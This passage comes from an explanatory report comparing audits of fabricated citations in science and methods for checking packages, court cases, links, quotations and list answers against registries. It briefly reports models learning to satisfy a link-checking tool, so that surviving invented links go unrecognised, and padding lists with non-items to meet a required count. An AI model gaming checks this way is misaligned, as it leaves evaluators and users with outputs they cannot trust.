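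The false links had disappeared because most of them joined a sampled inventor to someone outside the sample. After allowing for how the samples were drawn, Binette and colleagues estimated PatentsView's precision at 79% to 91%, depending on the dataset, although earlier tests had reported almost perfect results. They add in their 2024 paper that the bias can reverse a ranking. A program that makes many false links is penalized little in a small test, so it can get a higher F1 than one that performs better on the full data.

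The same risk arises with citation checkers if a developer tests them against a small registry. Suppose each record has a one in 500 million chance of being falsely linked to a given invented reference. A checker would then falsely link 0.02% of invented references with a registry of 100,000 records, and 18% with a registry of 100 million. An evaluator should therefore measure b with the full registry and the same search that the study uses.

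The mix of items in the test also matters. *Performance Bounds for Pairwise Entity Resolution* (Barnes, Miller and Dubrawski, 2015) shows that precision measured on a labelled set needs adjusting when matches are rarer in the full data, while recall does not. Similarly, the precision of flags falls as fabrications become rarer.

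## Why do audits of published papers disagree about how many references are fabricated?

The two largest audits of published papers cover much of the same literature, but one finds about 20 times as much fabrication as the other. Topaz and colleagues' audit in *The Lancet* covers 2.5 million papers published from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a US government archive of biomedical articles. They checked 97.1 million references and classed 4,046 as fabricated, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Zhao and colleagues sampled 10% of the same archive and estimate that its papers for August 2025 alone contained 8,140 hallucinated references.

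### The same archive in the same period

Finding 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million gives a rate of 0.004%. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is 0.27%, about 65 times as high. But the first rate is an average over three years in which fabrication rose steeply, and the second is for a single month near the end of that period.

Topaz and colleagues report 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025. They checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of the references they checked were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' figure for August 2025 is about 20 times that. The gap for August is probably a little wider, because Topaz and colleagues' *Lancet* rate was still rising.

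Real references wrongly flagged in the *Lancet* audit can't explain the gap. The audit's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real, and removing them would make the gap slightly larger. Either Topaz and colleagues missed the great majority of fabricated references, or Zhao and colleagues counted many real ones as hallucinated, or both.

### Subtracting a baseline

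Zhao and colleagues measure the monthly share of references that their program can't match, and treat the rise since ChatGPT's release as hallucination. They don't decide whether any particular reference is fabricated.

They exclude references without a title (18.2% of the total) and match the rest in the stages described earlier, ending with a Google Scholar search. In all four of their collections, the unmatched share stayed fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022 and then rose. They attribute the earlier unmatched references to formatting errors and works missing from the databases.

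To measure the rise, Zhao and colleagues fit a regression:

U = α + εₜ + γᵥ + error

U is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if matched. The term γᵥ gives each venue v, such as a journal or conference, its own unmatched rate. If authors start to cite a poorly indexed journal more often, this term accounts for the extra unmatched references. εₜ is the change in the unmatched rate in month t compared with November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. Multiplying εₜ by the number of references in that month gives the estimated number of hallucinated references.

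| Collection | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (mainly social science preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues then fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts and used it to project the last months of 2025. This gave 146,932 hallucinated references for the year, roughly twelve times the August total of 12,738. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, so an error in that archive's baseline would affect the total most. If the archive's true excess were 0.05 percentage points lower, the monthly count would fall by about 1,500.

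The method is a version of the Rogan–Gladen correction that takes the missed-link rate from older papers. Before chatbots, f was close to zero, so the flagged share q was close to a. If a hasn't changed since, the excess is

qₜ − q₀ = f(1 − a − b)

Zhao and colleagues don't divide the excess by 1 − a − b, so false links make their estimate too low. With a false-link rate of 30%, an excess of 0.27% would mean that 0.39% of references were fabricated. If ordinary failures have instead changed from a₀ to aₜ, the excess is

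qₜ − q₀ = f(1 − aₜ − b) + (aₜ − a₀)

The estimate therefore includes any increase in ordinary failures or in fabrication by paper mills, whether or not the mills use language models.

### Did ordinary matching failures stay constant?

**Indexing delay** may explain part of the excess. A paper from August 2025 may cite works that are only a few months old, whereas databases have had years to add the works cited in a paper from 2021. The regression accounts for a cited work's venue but not its age. If 5% of references are to works less than six months old, and 2% of those works are real but not yet in any database, delay alone would add 0.1 percentage points, more than a third of the excess in PubMed Central. The true effect is probably smaller, because Google Scholar adds new papers quickly. Delay also can't explain much of the rise seen in papers from 2023 and early 2024, because databases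 have had longer to add the works those papers cite. An evaluator could measure the effect by checking papers from 2022 against a 2022 copy of the registry.

A new citation format or a change in a parser could garble more titles. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of extracting references from 2,201 arXiv papers and found that the resulting lists overlapped by 85% to 94%, but this doesn't show whether each method worked as well in 2025 as in 2020. The four collections provide better evidence against this explanation. They use different sources of reference data, including LaTeX files, publishers' metadata and the archives' own parsers, and all show the steepest rise from mid-2024. A fault in one parser could not have caused that. If authors now use models to tidy their reference lists, ordinary failures may even have become rarer, in which case the method understates fabrication.

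Zhao and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to remove references to websites, so growth in these references affects the result only through the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly keeps 5% of web references, and web references grow from 4% to 6% of reference lists, the unmatched share rises by about 0.1 percentage points. The mix of papers on SSRN has also changed, because partnerships with journals such as *The Lancet* have brought in many papers from outside the social sciences. Zhao and colleagues found the same rise in unmatched references when they repeated the analysis with only social science papers.

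The most direct test of the assumption is a manual check in which eight students searched the internet, without tools based on language models, for 100 unmatched references per collection from the third quarter of 2025. If ordinary failures had become much more common, the students would have found more real works than the baseline method predicts. Zhao and colleagues report that the results broadly agree with the method's predictions.

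A sample of 100 can rule out a large error but not a small one. Suppose 0.10% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and the excess is 0.27%. The method then predicts that 73% of unmatched references are hallucinated. If the students had confirmed 73 of 100, the 95% interval would run from 64% to 81%, or 0.24% to 0.30% of all references. Drift in the baseline could then explain only a small part of the excess. However, the students may also have failed to find some real works in obscure journals, as Nature's reporters probably did, which would make the agreement look better than it is.

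Zhao and colleagues also found that arXiv subfields with more signs of model-written text have more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44). This is weaker evidence, because computer scientists use models heavily and cite very recent work, so a delay in indexing new papers could produce some of the correlation.

### Invented references with PubMed numbers

The *Lancet* audit has a much larger gap in coverage. Topaz and colleagues started with 125.6 million references but excluded 28.5 million that had no PubMed number. If Zhao and colleagues' fabrication rate of 0.27% holds for all 125.6 million, about 1.1% of the excluded references must be fabricated, compared with 0.013% of those checked. Such a large difference is plausible because invented articles normally lack PubMed numbers.

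It is less obvious how the 4,046 fabricated references got their PubMed numbers. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) points out that few journals ask authors for these numbers. The reader suspects that publishers or PubMed Central added most of the numbers with matching software, and that the software sometimes attached a real paper's number to an invented reference.

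If so, the audit mainly counted invented references that the publishers' software had already linked to a real record. The *Lancet* count for late 2025 is about 0.01% of all references, including the excluded ones. That is about 4% of Zhao and colleagues' estimate, so a false-link rate of 4% in the publishers' software would explain the whole gap. Such a rate would not be unusual, since the best method in Crossref's own test had a false-link rate of 1.9%.

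One case from the audit shows that the rate at which fabricated references get PubMed numbers must vary between journals. The audit could check 30 references in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, and 18 of them were fabricated. All 18 must have had PubMed numbers, which would be practically impossible if each fabricated reference had a 4% chance of getting one. The publisher's software or the authors must have attached numbers to nearly every reference.

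This complicates comparisons between publishers. Retraction Watch reports that one publisher's fabrication rate was more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals in the data. Part of that difference could come from how readily each publisher's software assigns identifiers. Zhao and colleagues, whose method doesn't need identifiers, found the highest rates in the lowest-impact tenth of journals and the lowest rates in the highest-impact tenth, but no steady trend in between.

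Topaz and colleagues may also have missed fabrications among the references they did check. Their validation estimated precision but not recall, as Practical Neurology notes. Each of the several filters they used to remove false alarms could also have removed actual fabrications. The final search included Google Scholar, whose citation-only entries could have made some fabricated references pass as real.

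Checking a random sample of 2,000 excluded references by hand could test the main explanation. The sample should contain about 22 fabrications if 1.1% of the excluded references are fabricated, but probably none if they are fabricated no more often than those already checked.

*The Lancet* does not seem to have published a formal reply to the audit. In the commentary published with it, two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that journals should retract papers with hallucinated references. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the audit gives too little detail about its methods, which bears on whether its count is right. Topaz and colleagues did validate their AI system on 500 records. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic"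 because it treats a passing citation the same as one that supports a paper's conclusions, a criticism that would apply even if the count were correct.

### Two counts for NeurIPS 2025

The audits of the NeurIPS 2025 conference also disagree. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 citations that GPTZero's program flagged and its staff confirmed. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an analysis of that list, counts 53 affected papers among the 4,841 GPTZero scanned, or 1.1%. Russinovich and colleagues report that roughly 5% of NeurIPS papers have at least two likely hallucinated references.

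The two figures use different thresholds, and applying the same threshold to both widens the gap. One paper contains at least 13 of GPTZero's 100 citations, which leaves at most 87 for the others. So fewer than 40 papers, about 0.8% of those scanned, can have two or more of these citations. Russinovich and colleagues' figure is at least six times as high.

They count real papers with substantially wrong author lists as fabricated, but GPTZero does too, so the difference in definitions explains little of the gap. GPTZero's list includes a real paper, "Expectation maximization pseudo labels", cited with entirely invented authors, and another, WebVoyager, credited to John Doe and Jane Smith. It even includes a paper on a reasoning test called MuSR whose citation leaves out two authors, adds one and gives the wrong conference.

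A better explanation is that GPTZero published a list of confirmed cases rather than attempting a complete count. Shmatko and colleagues report finding "100s of hallucinated citations" but list 100. Stringhini and Blackburn found 36 more in 50 of the listed papers. Nobody has published a similar check of the papers not on GPTZero's list.

Russinovich and colleagues' figure could also be too high. Judging by Stringhini and Blackburn's sample, NeurIPS papers have about 53 references each. If a program wrongly flagged 0.7% of real references, independently of one another, about one in twenty papers with no fabricated references would still get two or more wrong flags. In Badalova and Mayr's small test, RefChecker wrongly flagged half of the sound references. Russinovich and colleagues' procedure adds a second check by web search, which should remove many wrong flags. Their finding that rates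 rose at several conferences after ChatGPT's release is more reliable than the level of those rates, because a constant error rate would raise the rates for earlier years too.

Other audits of computing conferences mostly fall between the two figures. Naddaf and Quill describe an audit of nearly 18,000 papers at three conferences, which found at least one potentially hallucinated citation in 2.6% of the papers from 2025. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo estimated that 2–6% of papers at four other conferences in 2025 had citations that rephrased titles or referred to works they couldn't find. Denny and colleagues used a strict definition, had people confirm each case, and found a share of 2.3% at SIGCSE TS 2026, a computing education conference. These figures make GPTZero's 1.1% look like an undercount, though none of them is for NeurIPS.

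### From 65 papers to 110,000

Nature's news team estimated how many publications from 2025 contain invalid references, using a random sample of more than 4,000 with equal numbers per month from each of five large publishers. Grounded AI's software ranked the sample by how many serious citation errors each publication had and how closely those errors resembled ones in 20,000 papers that the company had generated with two AI models. The reporters checked only the top 100 and confirmed an invalid reference in 65. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 holds for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, about 114,000 contain an invalid reference, which Naddaf and Quill report as "more than 110,000".

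With 65 cases, chance alone gives the estimate a 95% interval of about 88,000 to 145,000 publications. The sample also weighted the five publishers equally, although they differ in size, and it included no small publishers, which have fewer resources for checking references.

The reporters probably missed some cases, because nobody checked a few hundred other publications that the software rated as having some risk. If 5% of 300 such publications had an invalid reference, the total would rise from 65 to 80 and the estimate to 140,000. But the team did not check any papers from before ChatGPT, so it could not subtract the invalid references that authors would have produced anyway.

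The 114,000 can't be compared directly with Zhao and colleagues' 146,932, because the first is a count of publications across all of science and the second is a count of references in four collections. The shares of affected papers are easier to compare. Nature's figure is 65 papers in 4,000, or 1.6%. Over Zhao and colleagues' study period, the share of PubMed Central papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 1.4 percentage points. The *Lancet* audit's figure for 2025 is one paper in 458, or 0.22%. The periods and subjects differ, but the two audits that don't depend on PubMed numbers, Nature's and Zhao and colleagues', give similar results, while the *Lancet* figure is about a seventh of Nature's.

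Naddaf and Quill seem to disagree with Zhao and colleagues about how well journals filter out fabricated references. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, told Nature that the company's software flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Their sample excludes manuscripts that were never published, so the two findings can both be true if editors reject the worst manuscripts but seldom correct the references in those they accept.

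### The audits side by side

| Audit | What counts | Where the auditors searched | Unit | Checks by hand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | a title that no database contains, in a reference with a PubMed number | PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex, Google Scholar | references and papers | validation on 500 records | 0.013% of checked references in late 2025; 0.22% of papers in 2025 |
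| Zhao and colleagues | unmatched titles above the level of November 2022 | OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, Google Scholar | references | 100 unmatched references per collection | 0.27% in PubMed Central, August 2025 |
| Shmatko and colleagues (GPTZero) | invented works and real works with badly wrong details | Google Scholar, PubMed, arXiv, Crossref, the web | references | every listed case | 100, in 1.1% of papers scanned |
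| Russinovich and colleagues | invented works and substantially wrong author lists | several bibliographic databases, then the web | papers with at least two | unresolved cases go to a web search by program | about 5% of NeurIPS 2025 papers |
| Naddaf and Quill | works that do not seem to exist | scholarly databases, journal archives, the web | publications with at least one | the 100 most suspicious | 1.6% of some 4,000 publications |

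The requirement for a PubMed number probably explains most of the gap between audits in biomedicine, although nobody has sampled the references it excludes to confirm this. The gap at NeurIPS is harder to explain because GPTZero's list is incomplete and RefChecker's error rate on NeurIPS papers is uncertain. Someone would have to check a random sample of RefChecker's flags, and of the papers GPTZero did not list, to find out how much each problem contributes.

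Fabrication rates also vary with the field and type of paper. İlter's corrected rate of 0.14% for surveys of language-model research is about half of Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central and a third of their rate for arXiv, although it comes from only 50 papers.

All the audits that compare years found an increase. The *Lancet* rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Xu and colleagues found that the share of affected papers at AI and security conferences rose by 80.9% in 2025. The audit of three conferences that Naddaf and Quill describe found a rise from about 0.3% of papers in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. GPTZero's list and Nature's sample each cover a single year, so they can't show a trend. An indexing delay could inflate some of these increases, but it can't explain the cases people confirmed by hand, such as Denny and colleagues'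 30 references, all from 2025 and 2026.

The two large audits also agree that fabrications are spread thinly over many papers. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. In PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by only 0.018 percentage points.

Both audits date the sharpest rise in fabricated references to mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. But that explains only about half a year of the delay, and Zhao and colleagues found the same timing in preprints, which appear within days. They suggest that fabrication increased when chatbots gained web search and research assistants that compile citations automatically.

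## How are quotations, court cases, links and other lists matched?

The error rates given so far come mostly from scholarly references, but models also list software packages, court cases, web links, quotations and short answers. The kinds of errors a check makes on such items depend largely on whether the registry is complete and whether identity is exact, meaning that there is only one correct way to write an item. For scholarly references, the registries are incomplete and the same reference can be written correctly in more than one way.

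| Item | Registry | Complete? | Exact identity? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software package | package index | nearly | yes | an invented name passes because someone registered it later |
| Court case | case-law database | no | partly, since names and numbers can disagree | a half-correct citation passes |
| Web link | the live web and its archives | no | nearly | a dead page that nobody archived looks invented |
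| Quotation | the quoted document | yes | no | a harmless change fails, or a change of meaning passes |
| Answer to a list question | reference list | often not | no | a correct extra answer looks invented |

### Software packages

Python programmers install packages from an index called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. Each name in an index belongs to one package. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and publish malware under it, a practice that security researchers call slopsquatting.

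Spracklen and colleagues measured package hallucination in 16 models from 2023 and 2024, using 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open-source models were hallucinated. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five newer models and found hallucination rates of 3.63% to 5.02%.

Churilov's program extracts names from install commands and import statements, then looks up each one in the live index by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It counts a name as absent only if all four lookups return "not found". The models wrote their code in April 2026 and the lookups took place in November, so the program also checks when each package was created. If a package was created after the model wrote its name, the name still counts as hallucinated.

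Without the dates, 25 of the 2,282 invented names would have passed as real after six months because someone had since registered them, a false-link rate of about 1%. This rate can be far higher for weaker models. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names hallucinated by small models running on a user's own computer already exist on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. An existence check accepts all of these names, although the programmer doesn't get the intended package.

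*Importing Phantoms* (2025) uses an earlier cut-off and counts a name as hallucinated if its package first appeared after the model's training data ends. This rule catches packages that attackers registered, but it also flags a real new package that a model found by searching the web.

Checks can also count real packages as invented. Churilov's earlier versions overstated every model's hallucination rate because they used package lists from 2025 and treated import names as package names. Programmers install PyYAML, for example, but write "import yaml" in their code. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a recheck reduced the count of hallucinated mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were correct import names, 51 were packages that already existed when the model wrote the code, and 44 were strings that no index would accept as a name. One more was a spelling variant, and the status of the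 other 11 remained unclear.

Python's standard library causes a similar error, because its modules come with the language and need no entry on PyPI. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), leaving these modules in raised the average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3% for models without a defence. Churilov's candidates included none of them, so the size of this error depends on how a program extracts names.

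Allowing small spelling differences helps when matching titles, but with packages it would count many invented names as real. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these are one edit away from a registered package. Allowing two edits would accept 81 of them. Package names are short and the two indexes hold about five million of them, so an invented name is nearly always spelled much like a registered one.

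The 104 shared names also show that agreement between models is weak evidence that a package exists. Churilov suggests that models learn the same informal names from tutorials, or extend a naming convention to packages that don't follow it.

### Court cases

A US case citation names the parties and gives a reporter citation, which locates the decision in a printed series of law reports. "15 F.3d 1338" means page 1338 of volume 15 of the Federal Reporter's third series. An evaluator can look up the reporter citation in a database such as CourtListener and compare the parties' names listed there with those in the brief.

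Checking only a case's citation numbers or only its name can produce false matches. A lookup by number accepts an invented case that has a real decision's numbers, and a search by name accepts an invented "Smith v. Jones" because real cases have that name too. If the numbers match a case between other parties, the citation may be invented or may contain a typing error, so the evaluator should also search for the names. If neither search finds a match, the case may be missing from the database.

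*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tests detection by inserting errors into real briefs. A replacement name must have a similarity below 0.9 to the true one, and a replacement reporter citation must not match any that CourtListener lists for the case. These conditions stop the benchmark from labelling a correct citation as wrong, but they exclude names very similar to the true one, which are probably the hardest to catch.

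Each brief contains a random number of errors, from zero to the number of citations. If every number is equally likely, about half the citations contain an error on average, so flags will be right much more often than in ordinary briefs.

A citation can also name a real case but point to the wrong page. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could detect citations to the wrong case and to the wrong page of the right case. The models missed wrong pages more often, because any page of the right case tends to discuss the same dispute and statute. GPT-5 caught 55.5% of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 11.6% of sound citations. Adding a grounding step raised these rates to 68.8% and 16.9%.

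Suppose a brief has 100 citations, ten of them to the wrong page. GPT-5 would flag about 16 citations without the grounding step and 22 with it. The step helps a lawyer who plans to check every flag, but it moves the number of flags further from the true count of ten. All ten citations are to real cases, so an evaluator counting invented cases should leave them out.

Published rates of legal hallucination can include both invented cases and false statements about real ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) for rates of 58% to 88%, depending on the model and the level of court. A rate that high doesn't imply that most of the cases were invented.

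Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions gives no rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without incident. It also misses invented cases that never came to a court's attention.

### Web links

A link that doesn't work may be invented, or it may have pointed to a real page that has since disappeared. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center estimate that a quarter of the web pages that existed between 2013 and 2023 are gone. To distinguish invented links from expired ones, evaluators check the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages saved since the 1990s. An archived copy shows that the address once worked.

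Rao and colleagues applied this test to reports by ten AI systems that search the web, two of them "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports. They requested each address and classed it as non-resolving if the server returned an error or didn't respond. They set aside one type of error (code 403), which usually means a site is blocking automated visitors. They called a non-resolving link stale if the Wayback Machine had a copy of the page, and hallucinated if it didn't. The share of links classed as hallucinated ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% across the ten systems. The paper gives a total of 53,090 links, but its counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269.

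Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds. However, they also acknowledge that the archive never visited some real pages, and each such page adds to the hallucinated count once it goes offline. Let d be the share of links that lead to real but dead pages, and c the share of those pages that the archive holds. The links labelled stale are then s = dc, and those labelled hallucinated are

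h = f + d(1 − c)

where f is the share that is really invented. Substituting d = s/c gives

f = h − s(1 − c)/c

The following table applies the formula to three systems, with two assumed values for c.

| System | Stale | Labelled hallucinated | Invented, if c = 80% | Invented, if c = 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 6.6% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 5.2% | 13.3% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
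| GPT-4.1 with search | 0% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

If the archive holds only 65% of the dead pages, OpenAI's agent may have invented almost nothing. The rate for Gemini's agent remains high under either assumption.

About 18 of GPT-4.1's 336 links were dead, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If all 18 had been real pages and the archive held half of such pages, the chance of finding no copies would be about one in 260,000. A long run of missing copies is therefore strong evidence of invention, although a single one proves little. A fault in the lookup could also produce such a run, for example if a system added a tracking code to every address and the archive had saved only the plain version. Three other OpenAI models also had no stale links, so a shared fault would be worth ruling out.

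Sites that resist automated checks can affect the result more than the archive does. In a second test by Rao and colleagues, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, which limits automated requests. The researchers opened a sample of these links by hand, found that the pages worked, and counted all Reddit links as live. This gave a non-resolving rate of 8.5%; counting them as dead would have given 26.7%.

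*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) is more cautious. It checks the archive only if the server returns a 404 or 410 error, meaning that the page doesn't exist, and it classes links with unclear errors as unknown. It describes links without an archived copy as likely hallucinated.

An invented link can also look live, because some sites return an ordinary page for any address. Models can also learn to satisfy the test. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that runs a similar check, the share of non-resolving links fell below 1%, but the tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links in the final answers. A browser check of 600 unclassified links found that 89% were live or merely blocked. Any invented links that remain are likely to be ones the tool can't recognise, so an evaluator would need a different test to count them.

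### Quotations and evidence passages

When a model quotes a document that the evaluator has, the registry is complete, because any real quotation must appear in the document. The hard part is deciding how much change to allow. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The treatment did not reduce the risk of stroke in older patients". The table shows how five rules treat three altered versions of it.

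| Rule | Lower-case "the" at the start | "not" left out | "not" replaced by an ellipsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every character must agree | fails | fails | fails |
| Ignore case, spacing and minor symbols | passes | fails | fails |
| Also allow an ellipsis | passes | fails | passes |
| Word similarity of at least 0.9 | passes | passes | passes |
| Any four-word fragment appears in the source | passes | passes | passes |

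The similarity in the fourth row is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words and T is the total number of words in both texts. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that compares research papers, uses this formula to verify quotations written by a model. The original sentence has 12 words and the version without "not" has 11, all of which match, so the similarity is 22/23, or 0.96, even though the two sentences have opposite meanings. In longer quotations, one missing word lowers the score even less.

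The rule in the last row is even looser. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's novels, uses a program to verify quotations from the King James Bible by searching for four-word fragments. Five of the eight fragments in the version without "not" also occur in the original sentence. If one fragment is enough, an invented verse could pass because it contains a stock phrase such as "and it came to".

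The choice of matching rule can change the ranking of models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked fourteen models 222 medical questions about four clinical guidelines and told them to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Exact matches counted, as did matches that differed only in case or formatting and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle.

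| Model | Exact | Case or formatting differs | Ellipsis | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 23.9% | 0.3% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 3.1% | 7.3% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 mini quotes more accurately than Claude Haiku 4.5 under the exact rule, but less accurately under the relaxed ones. Counting every inexact quotation as fabricated would raise Haiku's fabrication rate from 31% to 55% but barely change Opus's.

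A genuine quotation may not support the claim next to it. Claude Opus 5 attached a verified quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For example, one claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended aspirin without mentioning the week. A language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and it agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 70. The missing evidence was often elsewhere in the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, so a count of unsupported claims reflects poorly chosen quotations as well as fabrication.

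Some evaluators use the same check on models that grade other models' work. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a grader searches an AI agent's files to see whether the agent has adopted certain business rules. For each rule it marks as present, the grader must copy a passage from the files. A program then looks for that passage in the files, ignoring differences in case and spacing, and changes the verdict to "absent" if the passage isn't there. OpenNovelty likewise looks for the quoted evidence when it judges that an earlier paper undermines a claim of novelty, and withdraws the verdict if it can't find that evidence.

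Both checks remove credit or accusations that rest on invented passages, but neither can correct a grader that overlooked real evidence. They can also reject a sound verdict because the grader miscopied a word, and they don't test whether the passage supports the grader's conclusion.

Quotations from speech are harder to check, because the document may be inaccurate. An official record tidies up what a speaker said, and speech-recognition software makes mistakes, so two records of the same speech can differ in many words. McCammon (2025) found in *TimeStampEval* that ordinary similarity scores fail when a program searches an automatic transcript for a quotation from the official record. Using a similarity score to select a few candidate passages and a language model to choose among them raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. The model can recognise the same statement in different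 words, but it may overlook a missing "not", so an evaluator should test it on quotations with small changes of meaning.

### Lists of answers

Evaluators usually score answers to list questions against a reference list, as *ListQA* does. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) asked 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" and took the correct answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Wikidata typically listed about 600 answers per question.

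Every other answer counts as a hallucination, although many name real people. In an example about politicians born in New York, a chatbot lists Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago, so the answer is wrong but not fabricated. A politician who was born in New York would also count as a hallucination if Wikidata had no birthplace on record.

One method has the model write questions about its own answers, reply to them separately and then revise the list. The best version reduced Llama 65B's wrong answers from 2.95 to 0.68 per question and raised precision from 17% to 36%. Correct answers also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38 per question, so part of the improvement came from writing shorter lists.

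Suppose an evaluator asks a model for works of fiction by Jane Austen and uses her six best-known novels as the reference list. The model gives ten answers. Exact matching accepts only answers identical to a title on the list, while lenient matching accepts any answer with a Levenshtein similarity of at least 0.75 to a listed title.

| Answer | What it is | Exact | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride and Prejudice | correct | link | link |
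| Emma | correct | link | link |
| Persuasion | correct | link | link |
| Mansfield Park | correct | link | link |
| Sense & Sensibility | correct, with a symbol | no link | link (0.86) |
| Northanger Abby | correct, misspelled | no link | link (0.94) |
| Pride & Prejudice | duplicate | no link | link (0.84) |
| Lady Susan | correct, missing from the reference list | no link | no link |
| Mansfield Hall | invented | no link | link (0.79) |
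| Middlemarch | real, but by George Eliot | no link | no link |

Exact matching flags six of the ten answers, only one of which is invented. Lenient matching flags two real titles, *Lady Susan* and *Middlemarch*, and accepts the invented one, even though its flagged share of 20% looks much more reasonable than 60%.

If each reference title can be matched to only one answer, "Mansfield Hall" goes unmatched because "Mansfield Park" is the better match. "Pride & Prejudice" also goes unmatched, so this duplicate looks invented. The evaluator could remove duplicates first, but a program that used the same lenient matching rule would merge "Mansfield Hall" with "Mansfield Park" and hide the invention again. If a person merges the duplicate, nine distinct answers remain, and the one-to-one rule flags three of them. One of the nine is invented (11%), and two are wrong answers to the question (22%).

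**Extra answers in larger tests.** *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions that require extensive web searches, most with several answers. A language model decides which answers have the same meaning as one on the reference list. It is instructed to record all others as "excessive", whether or not they are true. In 10.3% of its responses, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent found every reference answer but added others. Gupta and colleagues attribute such additions to guessing or to failing to stop in time, but some could be correct answers missing from the reference list.

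*ListQA* rechecked 481 reference answers and found errors in eight (1.7%), mostly because the question was ambiguous. If DeepSearchQA's lists were faulty at the same rate, that could explain at most 1.7 of the 10.3 percentage points. They may be less reliable, because DeepSearchQA's answers are scattered across the web while ListQA takes each list from a single Wikipedia table. But reviewers researched every DeepSearchQA question again without seeing the answer.

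Two other audits found problems with reference answers. *CMASS* (2026) examined a question about how many of Louisa May Alcott's siblings had Anna Alcott Pratt as a sibling. The reference answer was two, based on a list of sisters, but another document mentioned a brother who lived for two days. *Bathys* (2026) reviewed BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find, and found misspelled reference answers and a question that fits Matthew Avery Modine as well as the listed answer, Rishi Kapoor.

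In *WideSearch*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask models for large tables, such as a 533-row list of every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from 2010 to 2025. Their program pairs rows by a key column, in this case the date, and compares the other columns by rules suited to their content. It agreed with human experts on about 98% of entries, but the experts used the same reference tables, so this comparison tests the matching and wouldn't reveal a concert missing from the tables. Pairing by key also makes some errors count twice. If a model gives a real concert the wrong date, the program finds one extra row and one missing row.

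Reference lists are more reliable when every answer comes from one short document. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight models to extract items such as requests or medications from 558 documents. They compared the program's verdicts on 400 entries with their own and found only five entries that were correct but missing from the reference lists.

One experiment tested what a model does when the required format demands more items than the document contains. Stating a minimum raised the share of lists with too many items from 34.5% to 55.4%. One email contained a single request, and a model that had to list at least three requests added the sign-off "Thanks, Alan" and a sentence that asked for nothing.

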